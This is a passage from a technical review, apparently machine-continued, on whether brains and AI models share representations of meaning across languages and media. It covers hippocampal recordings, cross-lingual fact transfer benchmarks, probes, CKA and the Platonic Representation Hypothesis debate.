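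A cell might also respond to a face and a name because the patient associates them, without representing what they have in common. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think the responses probably arise from experiencing pictures and words together. But people also associate different people with one another. Rey and colleagues compared their results with earlier recordings of cells that had responded to two different people. The strength of a cell's response differed between the two people no more often than between two pictures of the same person, although the timing differed more often. An observer would therefore often need recordings from other cells to tell which of the two people the patient was seeing.

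The responses may also come too late to be part of recognition. They start about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, whereas in the MEG study of 48 objects, the signal common to pictures and words began 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared. One of the patients in the 2005 study mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A multi-unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", so its activity matched what the patient believed the pictures showed. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, which suggests concept cells matter more for memory than for recognition.

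Silent naming is unlikely to explain the responses to pictures, because in the 2020 recordings cells responded to pictures sooner than to names. If a cell became active only once the patient had found the name, it should have taken longer to respond to pictures. Mental imagery could still explain the responses to names, since a patient who reads "Halle Berry" may picture her face, and the cell may respond to that.

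### English and Spanish in the same cells

Yan, Chavez and colleagues (2026), in *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, recorded from hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four epilepsy patients who were equally fluent in English and Spanish. The patients had learned both languages by about the age of five and used both every day (Yan, 2026, *The tower that never fell*). All four listened to matched stories and podcasts in the two languages for about two hours, and two of them also read 99 matched phrases aloud and talked with native speakers of each language for 32 to 99 minutes (Dolan, 2026, *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*).

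The researchers first checked whether any neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation. Some did, firing strongly for both "friends" and "amigos", for example, and weakly for both "and" and "y". But usually only a few in every hundred neurons responded this way.

They then measured each neuron's semantic tuning, a profile of how its firing depends on the meanings of words. For most neurons, the English and Spanish profiles differed substantially. A cell might fire strongly for "dog" but not for "perro". Yet nearly the same neurons contributed to both languages, and to nearly the same degree, so each language did not have its own cells.

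The researchers represented each word as a point defined by the activity of all the recorded neurons, then measured the distances between points. Pairs of words that were close together in English tended to be close together in Spanish. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that this remained true when the researchers left out the cross-language neurons, so those few neurons cannot have produced the whole effect.

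The two languages had different readout axes, the directions in this space along which meanings vary. Yan describes the Spanish axes as a rotation of the English ones. This resembles the earlier toy example in which French swapped two coordinates. The researchers also rotated the English responses to predict the response to a held-out Spanish word. This is stronger evidence than similar distances alone because it shows that a rule relating the languages extends to a new word. In the terms used earlier, the code is equivariant. Yan and colleagues suggest that the different axes may keep the languages from interfering with each other.

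They compared these results with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a language model trained on text in many languages. Words were arranged similarly in the model and the hippocampus, and both combined a shared geometry with different readout axes. But mBERT relied more on spelling, such as the letters that "universe" and "universo" have in common. So similar spelling or sound is less likely to explain the whole match between the languages in the brain.

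Yan and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus encodes a "language-independent internal model for meaning". Their results show a regular relation between the English and Spanish patterns, but this relation does not require a third pattern that belongs to neither language. For example, mBERT and the hippocampus have similar geometries without sharing a store of meanings. Silent translation seems unlikely to explain the relation, because if the patients had turned every Spanish word into English, their neurons should have had more similar tuning in the two languages.

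Representations described as "shared" or "preserved" can be only modestly similar. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) reports a related study of 15 patients who listened to English stories. The distances among neural responses to nouns in one story had an average correlation of 0.21 with the distances among responses to the same nouns in another story, compared with about zero for mismatched words. This correlation was highly reliable, but far below the 1 expected from an exact copy.

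The bilingual sample was also small and unusual. All the patients were early bilinguals, and the study covered only two related languages. One patient was recorded under general anaesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. Dolan reports that this patient's data largely matched the others', which is plausible because Katlowitz (2025) found signs that hippocampal neurons continue to process meaning under anaesthesia.

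### Shared cells or shared geometry

Concept-cell experiments suggest that the same neurons represent a meaning across different forms, whereas the bilingual study suggests that neurons change their preferences between languages and only the geometry of their responses stays similar. However, the concept-cell experiments mostly compared pictures with names, and a name such as "Halle Berry" is the same in English and Spanish. The bilingual study changed the language and used no pictures. Both results could be right if hippocampal cells respond differently to a change of modality than to a change of language.

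The numbers also differ less than the conclusions do. Only 8 of 993 units in 2005 responded to both a picture and a name, and in 2020 only 35 of 450 responded to any of the items. Cross-language neurons were also a small minority. Researchers looking for concept cells closely examine the few cells with large responses, while the bilingual analysis used the whole population. The criteria are too different for an exact comparison, but neither approach found that most cells respond in the same way to every form of a meaning.

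Concept cells are also poorly suited to representing how similar meanings are. If each concept activated only its own cells, all concepts would be equally far apart, and DOG would be no closer to CAT than to GALAXY. Yan and Hayden simulated populations of concept cells and found that the distances between words had almost no correlation with those in GPT-2, an English language model. The distances in real neurons did correlate with GPT-2's, and the correlation grew as the researchers included more neurons.

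Those recordings covered 498 neurons and 7,346 spoken words. Individual neurons responded to many unrelated words. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, likewise found that the meaning of a word depended on the joint activity of many cells. Yan and Hayden suggest that researchers are more likely to see dedicated cells when they show a few familiar people one at a time than when they use natural speech, which includes thousands of concepts and tends to reveal cells that each help represent many of them.

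The pace of speech could also contribute. The patients heard a word about every 0.38 seconds, but the 2005 study measured responses from 0.3 to 1 second after a picture appeared. If a cell responded to a spoken name with the same delay, its activity would overlap with the next two words, and an analysis of running speech could make the cell look less selective than it is.

In all 15 patients, neurons changed their tuning from one English story to another, unlike the concept cells that responded regardless of context. Some of the difference between English and Spanish tuning may therefore come from changes that would also occur within one language. Matched stories reduce this problem, but the best baseline is how much a neuron's tuning changes between two recordings of similar material in the same language.

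Recordings outside the hippocampus also show differences between languages. Ojemann (2013), in *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language*, reviews recordings from the temporal cortex during awake surgery and concludes that individual neurons belong to different networks for naming in different languages. As in the stimulation studies, however, these differences may not involve meaning. A more direct test would be to record from the same cells while presenting bilingual patients with a picture of a dog, "dog" and "perro" separately, many times each, and then using the words in stories.

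### Reading and listening

Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, changed only the modality, presenting the same 152 short sentences in writing and in speech to 21 epilepsy patients. They recorded from more than 1,000 neurons, across much more of the brain.

Near the sensory areas, the researchers found cells that responded to only one modality. A neuron in the fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising written words, fired about 170 milliseconds after each written word but did not respond to speech. A neuron in the superior temporal gyrus, which processes sounds, began firing about 50 milliseconds after a spoken sentence started and rarely fired during reading. Any inner speech the patients used while reading was apparently not enough to activate it. Farther from the sensory areas, mainly in the middle temporal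 gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, some cells responded to both written and spoken sentences. Some of these responded more strongly to questions than to statements in both modalities.

This pattern fits the idea that representations become less dependent on modality at later stages of processing. But the editors of *eLife*, which published the study as a reviewed preprint, called the evidence for its central claims incomplete. They wanted better estimates of how many neurons encode each property, and more rigorous tests of whether a cell's responses to reading predict its responses to speech. A cell could be active in both tasks because both require attention. A preference for questions concerns the type of sentence, so it does not show whether the same cells represent DOG in print and in speech.

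## Whether models give the same answer across languages and media

A language model's answers are behavioural evidence, like people's response times in the picture-naming experiments. Researchers ask the model the same question in several forms and compare the answers, without examining its internal workings. The forms might be English and Hindi, or typed text, an image of that text, a picture and a spoken recording. Researchers measure accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each form, and agreement, which is the share of questions that get the same answer in every form.

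A model may also answer the same question differently in the same language, because it usually picks its words partly at random. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by sampling twenty answers to each question and comparing how often each answer comes up in each language. All four models in the study were still inconsistent across languages.

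### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly in English and 80 per cent in French, and that an error in one language makes an error in the other no more likely.

| | French correct | French wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English correct | 64% | 16% |
| English wrong | 16% | 4% |

If a model is correct 80 per cent of the time in each of two languages and its errors are unrelated, both answers are correct 64 per cent of the time. If its accuracy rises to 95 per cent in each language, that figure rises to about 90 per cent, even though the errors are still unrelated. More accurate models therefore look more consistent even if nothing else about them has changed.

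A model's errors in different languages are rarely independent, since an obscure fact is hard to recall in any language. Agreement somewhat above the level expected from independent errors is therefore weak evidence that two languages share a store of facts. The same wrong answer in both languages, such as the same wrong year in Hindi and Hebrew, is stronger evidence because it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

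Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) corrected more carefully for accuracy in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They compared a model's direct answers with those it gave when it also reasoned through each question in several other languages. Agreement rose from 49.8 to 74.1 per cent, but accuracy rose too. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was correct, and measured how often the direct answers agreed in each group. If those rates had stayed the same, the gain in accuracy alone would have raised agreement to 68.1 per cent, so only the remaining 6 points were a gain in consistency itself.

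*PolyFact* (Von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in twelve languages. The method that produced the most accurate answers to questions like those in training did not produce the most consistent answers across languages.

### Using a fact learned in another language

Jiang and colleagues (2020), Kassner and colleagues (2021) and Qi and colleagues (2023) found that models' accuracy on factual questions depended on the language of the question. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that it still does, based on tests of 30 models on the same trivia in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several of them did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

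Such tests cannot show whether a model uses in Hebrew a fact it learned in Hindi, because it may have read that fact in both languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A model wrote questions from these articles, and people checked the questions and their translations. The final set has 384 questions, each in all twelve languages, which models must answer without looking anything up.

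The transfer score is the percentage of questions answered correctly in the article's language that the model also answers correctly in another language. In early 2025, GPT-4o had the highest score among eight models, at 67.0. Four small open models scored between 17 and 40.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, found that this score penalises a model for inconsistent answers even when it does equally well in every language. A model that answers each question correctly on half of its attempts, whatever the language, would have a transfer score of only 50, because half of the questions it gets right in one language would go wrong in the next by chance. A model that is right on 90 per cent of attempts would score 90.

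They instead put each question to a model ten times in each language and fitted a straight line relating its success in the original language to its success in the others. An adjusted score of 85 means that a model that always answers a question correctly in the original language should answer it correctly about 85 per cent of the time in the others. If it succeeds half the time in the original, it should succeed about 42 per cent of the time in the others. The table shows seven of the twenty models they tested.

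| Model | Accuracy in other languages (%) | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0 | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash scores 12 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on transfer but only 3 points higher after the adjustment, which is within the margin of error. Most of its advantage comes from having learned more facts. GPT-OSS-120B has learned far fewer facts than Claude Opus 4.7, but a larger share of them transfers to other languages.

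Bajpai and colleagues divided the models by the date of their training data. The median adjusted score on ECLeKTic was 65 for the older group and 75 for the newer one, so their description of progress as stalled seems too strong. Progress was clearer on a mathematics test, where the median rose from 91 to 98. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the study and may do better.

### Why an answer changes with the language

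A model that answers a question correctly in Hindi but not in Hebrew may have misread the Hebrew question, stored the fact in a way that it cannot retrieve from a Hebrew question, or found the answer but failed to express it in Hebrew.

To test whether Gemini 2.0 Flash could handle the languages, Goldman and colleagues gave it the relevant article along with each question. The share of questions it answered correctly in both languages rose from 34.5 to 94.3 per cent. The model could evidently understand most of the translated questions and write the answers, so its main difficulty was recalling the facts.

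Names seem to cause much of this difficulty. When *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) kept the names in translated questions as they were in the original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 per cent of the accuracy they had lost through translation. Differences between scripts fit the same explanation. Bajpai and colleagues found an average adjusted score of 79 on ECLeKTic when the two languages shared a script and 62 when they did not. In mathematics, where names hardly matter, the two averages were almost equal. A model may therefore have a fact about a person but fail to recognise the person's name in Hebrew letters.

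Piratla and colleagues also argue that a wrong answer often reflects low confidence rather than missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 when asked in Hindi what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Its answers in other languages varied more but centred on about the same year. If a model could not retrieve a fact at all in a second language, averaging more answers should not bring its results in the two languages closer together. For about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic questions, the researchers could not distinguish the average of ten answers in the original language from the average in the others. However, a model could also guess a year near 1992 from a rough idea of what kind of organisation Kreeda Bharti was.

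Diskind and colleagues found that models can often recover a missing answer by reasoning in another language. On ECLeKTic, direct answers were correct 38.4 per cent of the time, compared with 44.6 per cent when the model reasoned in the language of the question and 47.6 per cent when it reasoned in English. The best result from a single attempt was 53.1 per cent, when the model first worked out where the fact was likely to come from and then chose a language. For example, when asked in Italian where the jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires after reasoning in English, but gave the correct answer, the National University of La Plata, after reasoning in Spanish.

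The method also raised accuracy from 54.6 to 70.4 per cent on facts that appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. A model can therefore get a fact wrong in a language even when its training data probably included the fact in that language.

Sometimes a model's answer changes between languages because it relies on a different source. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only the non-English article contained the fact, the commercial models answered about equally well in both languages. When the articles contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. This change of answer does not mean that the models understood the question differently in each language, because they had to choose between two accounts.

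It is harder to tell from a model's answers alone whether it represented the right answer internally but then gave a wrong one. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a more direct test, which uses a classifier to check whether the model's activations distinguish true claims from false ones before the model answers.

### Typed text, images of text and pictures

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models the same questions as typed text, as an image of the text and as a mixture of the two. They also had each model transcribe the image, and their main scores include only the questions it transcribed correctly. Agreement across the three forms ranged from 6.6 per cent for the weakest model to 90.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Most models did best with typed text.

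Part of the test consisted of newly written systems of equations, which no model could have seen in training. The table gives four models' results on these problems. The fifth column is the product of the three accuracies, which is how often all three answers would be correct if the errors were independent.

| Model | Typed (%) | Mixed (%) | Image (%) | Expected if independent (%) | Observed agreement (%) |
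|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 87.2 | 87.9 | 75.2 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 91.9 |

GPT-5-mini gives the same answer across different forms of a question far more often than GPT-4o-mini does, but its agreement rate is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. GPT-4o-mini's rate is well above that level. GPT-5-mini's higher agreement rate therefore comes from making fewer errors, and it makes too few to show whether they are the same in each form.

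The gap in accuracy between typed text and images of text has shrunk in OpenAI's models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 per cent with typed text and 77.0 with images, while GPT-5-mini scored 89.3 and 87.8. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small gap for GPT-5.2, which scored 92.3 and 90.9 on the same test under different conditions. With real documents, GPT-5.2's results depended on the type of document. Its accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent with text to 71.7 with screenshots for Wikipedia pages, but rose from 51.9 to 77.3 for scientific papers.

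Sun and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6 per cent of school mathematics problems as typed text but only 30.7 per cent as images. When it transcribed the image first and then received the transcript as a new question, it solved 94.8 per cent, so it could already read the problems. Models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the problems were images, leaving out the intermediate steps, and training them on their own reasoning from typed problems closed the gap. A model may therefore extract the same meaning from both forms but reason less about it when the input is an image. Van Sprang and colleagues had told their models to reason step by step, which may be why many of those models lost less accuracy on images.

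An image of the word "dog" is still writing, so these tests provide little evidence about photographs. Finding text with the same content as a picture is harder because one usually contains something the other lacks. *SEAM* (2025), a benchmark that pairs pictures with equivalent notation, includes chess positions. The standard text code for a position records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board does not always show, so a model could choose different moves for the two and be right both times.

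### Speech

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) found that voice models were on average 40.4 percentage points less accurate than text models, with the widest gap on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. But the voice and text models were different models, and the voice models may be worse at reasoning whether the question is spoken or written.

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the same four models matched spoken and written questions. All four did worse with speech. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni was about 13 points less accurate with speech than with text. Transcribing the speech and passing the transcript to a language model recovered 7.5 of those points. On another test, transcribing first made the results worse, so errors in recognizing the words explain at most part of the gap.

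The size of the loss also depends on how much the task relies on exact words. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni-30B in Persian. The model answered 97.8 per cent of questions about Wikipedia passages correctly from text and 92.2 per cent from audio. When it had to pick out names, its score fell from 0.37 with text to 0.14 with audio, on a scale from 0 to 1. It identified the metre of poems better from audio, which carries the rhythm. These studies used different questions and models, so they do not show whether the gap between speech and text is closing.

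### What a matching answer shows

A model that answers correctly in both German and Hebrew may have learned the fact separately in each language. ECLeKTic makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because a fact missing from the Hebrew Wikipedia may appear elsewhere in Hebrew. Newer models may also have trained on the benchmark itself. An example from Piratla and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They found the name of Pavagadh, a Hindu holy site, on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet a model answered a question about the site correctly in almost every language.

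Goldman and colleagues point out that even genuine transfer could come from translation instead of a shared representation. The Gemini models' written reasoning makes this a serious possibility. Bajpai and colleagues examined the text that two of these models produce before answering ECLeKTic questions. At least 95 per cent of it was in English, though most of the questions were not. They did not see the models translate whole questions first, but switching this reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its adjusted score from 81.7 to 60.4. Some of the agreement between, say, its French and Hebrew answers may therefore come from working out both in English.

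## Comparing whole representation spaces

Many researchers test whether a model represents German and Hebrew sentences in the same way by comparing whole sets of activations, rather than searching for a single feature such as one for DOG. They take hundreds or thousands of items in two forms, such as sentences and their translations, and test whether the two sets of activation vectors have the same overall arrangement. These methods can compare two languages in one model, two models that learned different languages, or a language model and an image model.

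### Rotations and tables of similarities

Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection, R, that best aligns one set of vectors with another. Let X be a table of English sentence vectors and Y a table of French ones, with each sentence and its translation in the same row. After centring both tables on zero, the method chooses R to minimise ‖XR − Y‖², the total squared distance between the transformed English vectors and the corresponding French ones.

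When vectors have thousands of coordinates, a rotation can align even wrongly paired words fairly well. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared vectors for the same words in different models and found a Procrustes similarity of 0.77, but shuffled words scored 0.40. A better test is whether a rotation fitted on other words moves "dog" close to "chien".

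Researchers first used such maps on word vectors, which models learn from which words appear near each other. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues linked the word vectors of different languages with a linear map, and later researchers found that a rotation was often enough, even without a bilingual dictionary to fit it. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues trained separate BERT models on different languages and aligned them with a linear map. This was evidence against one explanation of the overlap between languages in models such as multilingual BERT, which was that the languages shared pieces of words.

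Another approach compares tables of similarities without finding a rotation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common version. Researchers subtract the average vector from each set of sentence vectors, then compute the dot product of every pair within the set. This gives a table K for English and a table L for French. CKA is the cosine between the tables, ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖‖L‖). It equals 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, reflection or uniform change of scale.

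Zhou and colleagues applied CKA to small language models, each trained on a single language, with no shared training text or parameters. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average score in the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Models trained on more text were more alike. Two languages can therefore have similar geometry without joint training.

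A high CKA score can also arise without shared meaning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained a language model to match people's fMRI responses to 627 sentences, which raised its CKA with those responses from 0.10 to 0.34. Training on targets that no longer corresponded to the sentences still raised the score to as much as 0.31.

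### Subtracting each language's average

In a multilingual model, part of the difference between languages may be a constant shift. In the earlier example with two animals, the third coordinate was 1 for every English word and 5 for every French word. The average English vector was (1, 1, 1) and the average French vector was (1, 1, 5). Subtracting each language's average from its words gives the following vectors.

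| Word | Original code | Code with a swap in French |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| cat | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| chien | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| chat | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

In the original code, "dog" and "chien" are now identical. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of multilingual search, attributes this method to Libovický and colleagues, who proposed in 2020 that multilingual representations have a language-specific and a language-neutral component. If a language adds the same vector to every word, as in z = z_C + z_ℓ, subtracting that language's average removes the vector and leaves only differences in meaning.

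The last column shows that "chien" has the same vector as "cat" after the subtraction, because the first two French coordinates are still swapped. Subtracting averages would also fail to correct any other rotation, or a French code that stretched one coordinate. Yan and colleagues found that multilingual BERT, like the hippocampus, has different readout axes for different languages, and subtracting averages would not remove that difference.

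The languages can also remain distinguishable after their averages are made equal. A linear regression can no longer predict the language from the vectors, because its slope is zero. But if French vectors are more spread out than English ones in some direction, a more flexible classifier could still tell them apart. In 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, which finds the main directions along which a language's vectors lie and removes them all. This may also remove some meaning, if any of those directions carry it.

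Subtracting each language's average can remove meaning. If the French sample is mostly about dogs and the English sample mostly about cats, the difference between the averages will partly reflect the difference between dogs and cats. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) avoids this by computing the averages from parallel sentences, which have the same content in each language.

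### Probes carried from one language to another

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to detect whether a sentence contains a negation. Training a probe in one language and testing it in another is a form of cross-decoding, so it would detect the swap in the French code.

Probes trained on one language often work in others. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that negation probes transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on English to recognise grammatical sentences also worked in other languages. However, transfer can depend on the training language. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, probes trained on other languages transferred less well than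 those trained on English, which would be expected if English dominates that model's representations.

How well a probe transfers also seems to depend on the distance between the languages. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested probes that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct, and they consistently transferred worst to the most distant language. Rahbar tested probes that detect subject-verb agreement errors in XGLM-1.7B across seventeen languages. Their accuracy in a new language fell as the grammatical distance between the languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66.

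This trend is hard to interpret because some probes did not work even in their own language. They scored 0.375 in Hindi, 0.433 in Urdu, 0.493 in Turkish and 0.497 in Arabic, when guessing would score 0.5. These are four of the five languages most distant from the rest. Without them the correlation weakens to −0.47, but removing them also narrows the range of distances, which would weaken it anyway. Rahbar concludes that the data cannot separate the effect of distance from that of unreliable probes.

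*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), which tested a speech model, partly corrects for this by dividing a probe's accuracy in a new language by the accuracy of that language's own probe. Transfer was high between Hindi and Urdu and between Lao and Thai, but poor between English and Hindi. Hindi and Urdu sound much alike, so some of the transfer between them could come from sound. The text probes have a different limitation, because they test grammar, negation and confidence, which are much broader properties than the concept DOG.

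To test whether the model uses what the probes detect, Rahbar added the grammar direction from one language to the model's activations while it processed another. In 223 of 272 ordered pairs of languages, this strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence more than random directions of the same size did. At least for agreement errors, a direction found in one language can affect the output in another.

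### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Pictures and text have less in common than two languages do, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world.

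Huh and colleagues mainly argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so models that can do more have fewer ways to differ. They also prove convergence for an idealised learner in which the dot product of the vectors for a and b equals log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], plus a constant. This value is large if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance, as dogs and leads do. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, dogs and leads occur together equally often in pictures and descriptions, so a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on text arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not correspond this exactly, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

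To test the hypothesis on real models, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions and counted shared nearest neighbours. For each item i, they found the k closest images according to the image model and the k closest captions according to the language model. The score for the item is the fraction in common:

s_i = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Suppose there are six captioned photographs and k = 2. The image model places the dog closest to the wolf and the cat, while the language model places the dog's caption closest to the captions for the cat and the lead. Only the cat appears in both lists, so the dog scores 1/2. The score for the two models is the average over all six items.

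In this small set, a score of 1/2 would mean very little, because the score expected by chance, k/(N − 1), is 2/5. For k = 10 and N = 1,024, the chance score is about 1 per cent. Neighbours are found within each set of vectors, so the score is not affected by any separation between images and text, such as the modality gap in jointly trained models.

Huh and colleagues found that language and image models agreed more when either model was better and when the captions were more detailed. But the highest score was only 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The researchers left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

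### Local, coarse or global agreement

Several studies in 2026 disputed what this evidence shows. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. In February, Gröger and colleagues pointed out that comparisons of deeper models involve more pairs of layers, so the highest score tends to be larger even by chance. To correct for this, they applied their shuffling baseline to the highest score. They set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the highest scores from shuffled captions exceed, and replaced the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s was below τ.

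Before this calibration, CKA between image and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that, as models improve, they converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

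*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) argued that 1,024 items are too few to show detailed agreement. An image model and a language model may both match one car with another simply because the set contains only two cars. With millions of items, the image model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues kept the original items but searched for each item's neighbours in much larger collections.

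| Items to search | Agreement, k = 1 | Agreement, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

These scores are still far above chance, but almost none of the closest neighbours are the same. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Agreement between images and text stayed stable only when k was set to one per cent of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

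Gröger's "local" agreement and Koepke's "coarse" agreement are largely the same finding. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about one per cent of the set, the proportion at which Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement. Neither result supports the strongest version of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, in which all distances would match.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons easier by ordering the criteria for agreement from strong to weak. Two models that agree on every distance also agree on which distances are larger. They therefore agree on how the other items rank by closeness to the dog, including which ten are nearest. Meeting a weaker criterion does not guarantee meeting a stronger one. For example, if one model's distances were the squares of the other's, the neighbours would be the same but CKA could fall.

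The papers disagree on whether global agreement grows with model size. Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. The largest chance score comes from the layers that spread items over the most dimensions, and in some model families it grows at least as fast as the real score. The table shows the average correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models.

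| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, so their correlations are very uncertain. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. The disappearance of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence. Trends in shared neighbours can also be fragile. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation changed from 0.84 to −0.92 when the researchers stopped clipping extreme values before the comparison.

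On the other side of this dispute, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that image and language models increasingly share a global structure, even though their distances agree much less. Its measure compares spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. But Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared, so the measure adds little evidence of agreement beyond neighbours.

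Shi and colleagues also interpret the fall in Koepke's scores differently. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test requires agreement about smaller differences. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, differing mainly in emphasis. However, Shi and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of image models also falls as the collection grows, at a rate that would more than halve it in a collection 64 times as large. Some of the fall in Koepke's scores may therefore be unrelated to the difference between pictures and text.

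Another disagreement is about newer language models. Koepke and colleagues found that the predicted link between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and agreement with image models did not hold for language models stronger than those Huh and colleagues had tested. In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this partly to the captions. Across 21 language models, they measured the correlation between MMLU scores and agreement with an image model. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26, not statistically significant, with another set of short captions. With detailed descriptions written by people it was 0.66, and still 0.59 after a language model had shortened them to a tenth of their length. The length of a caption seems to matter less than whether it cleanly describes what is visible.

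Their result contradicts the claim that the trend has stopped for newer models, but not the claim that agreement is coarse, because they also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. With good captions, image and language models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions did not close the gap either. Agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, and when measured by the rank order of all distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between image models.

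### What a similar geometry makes possible

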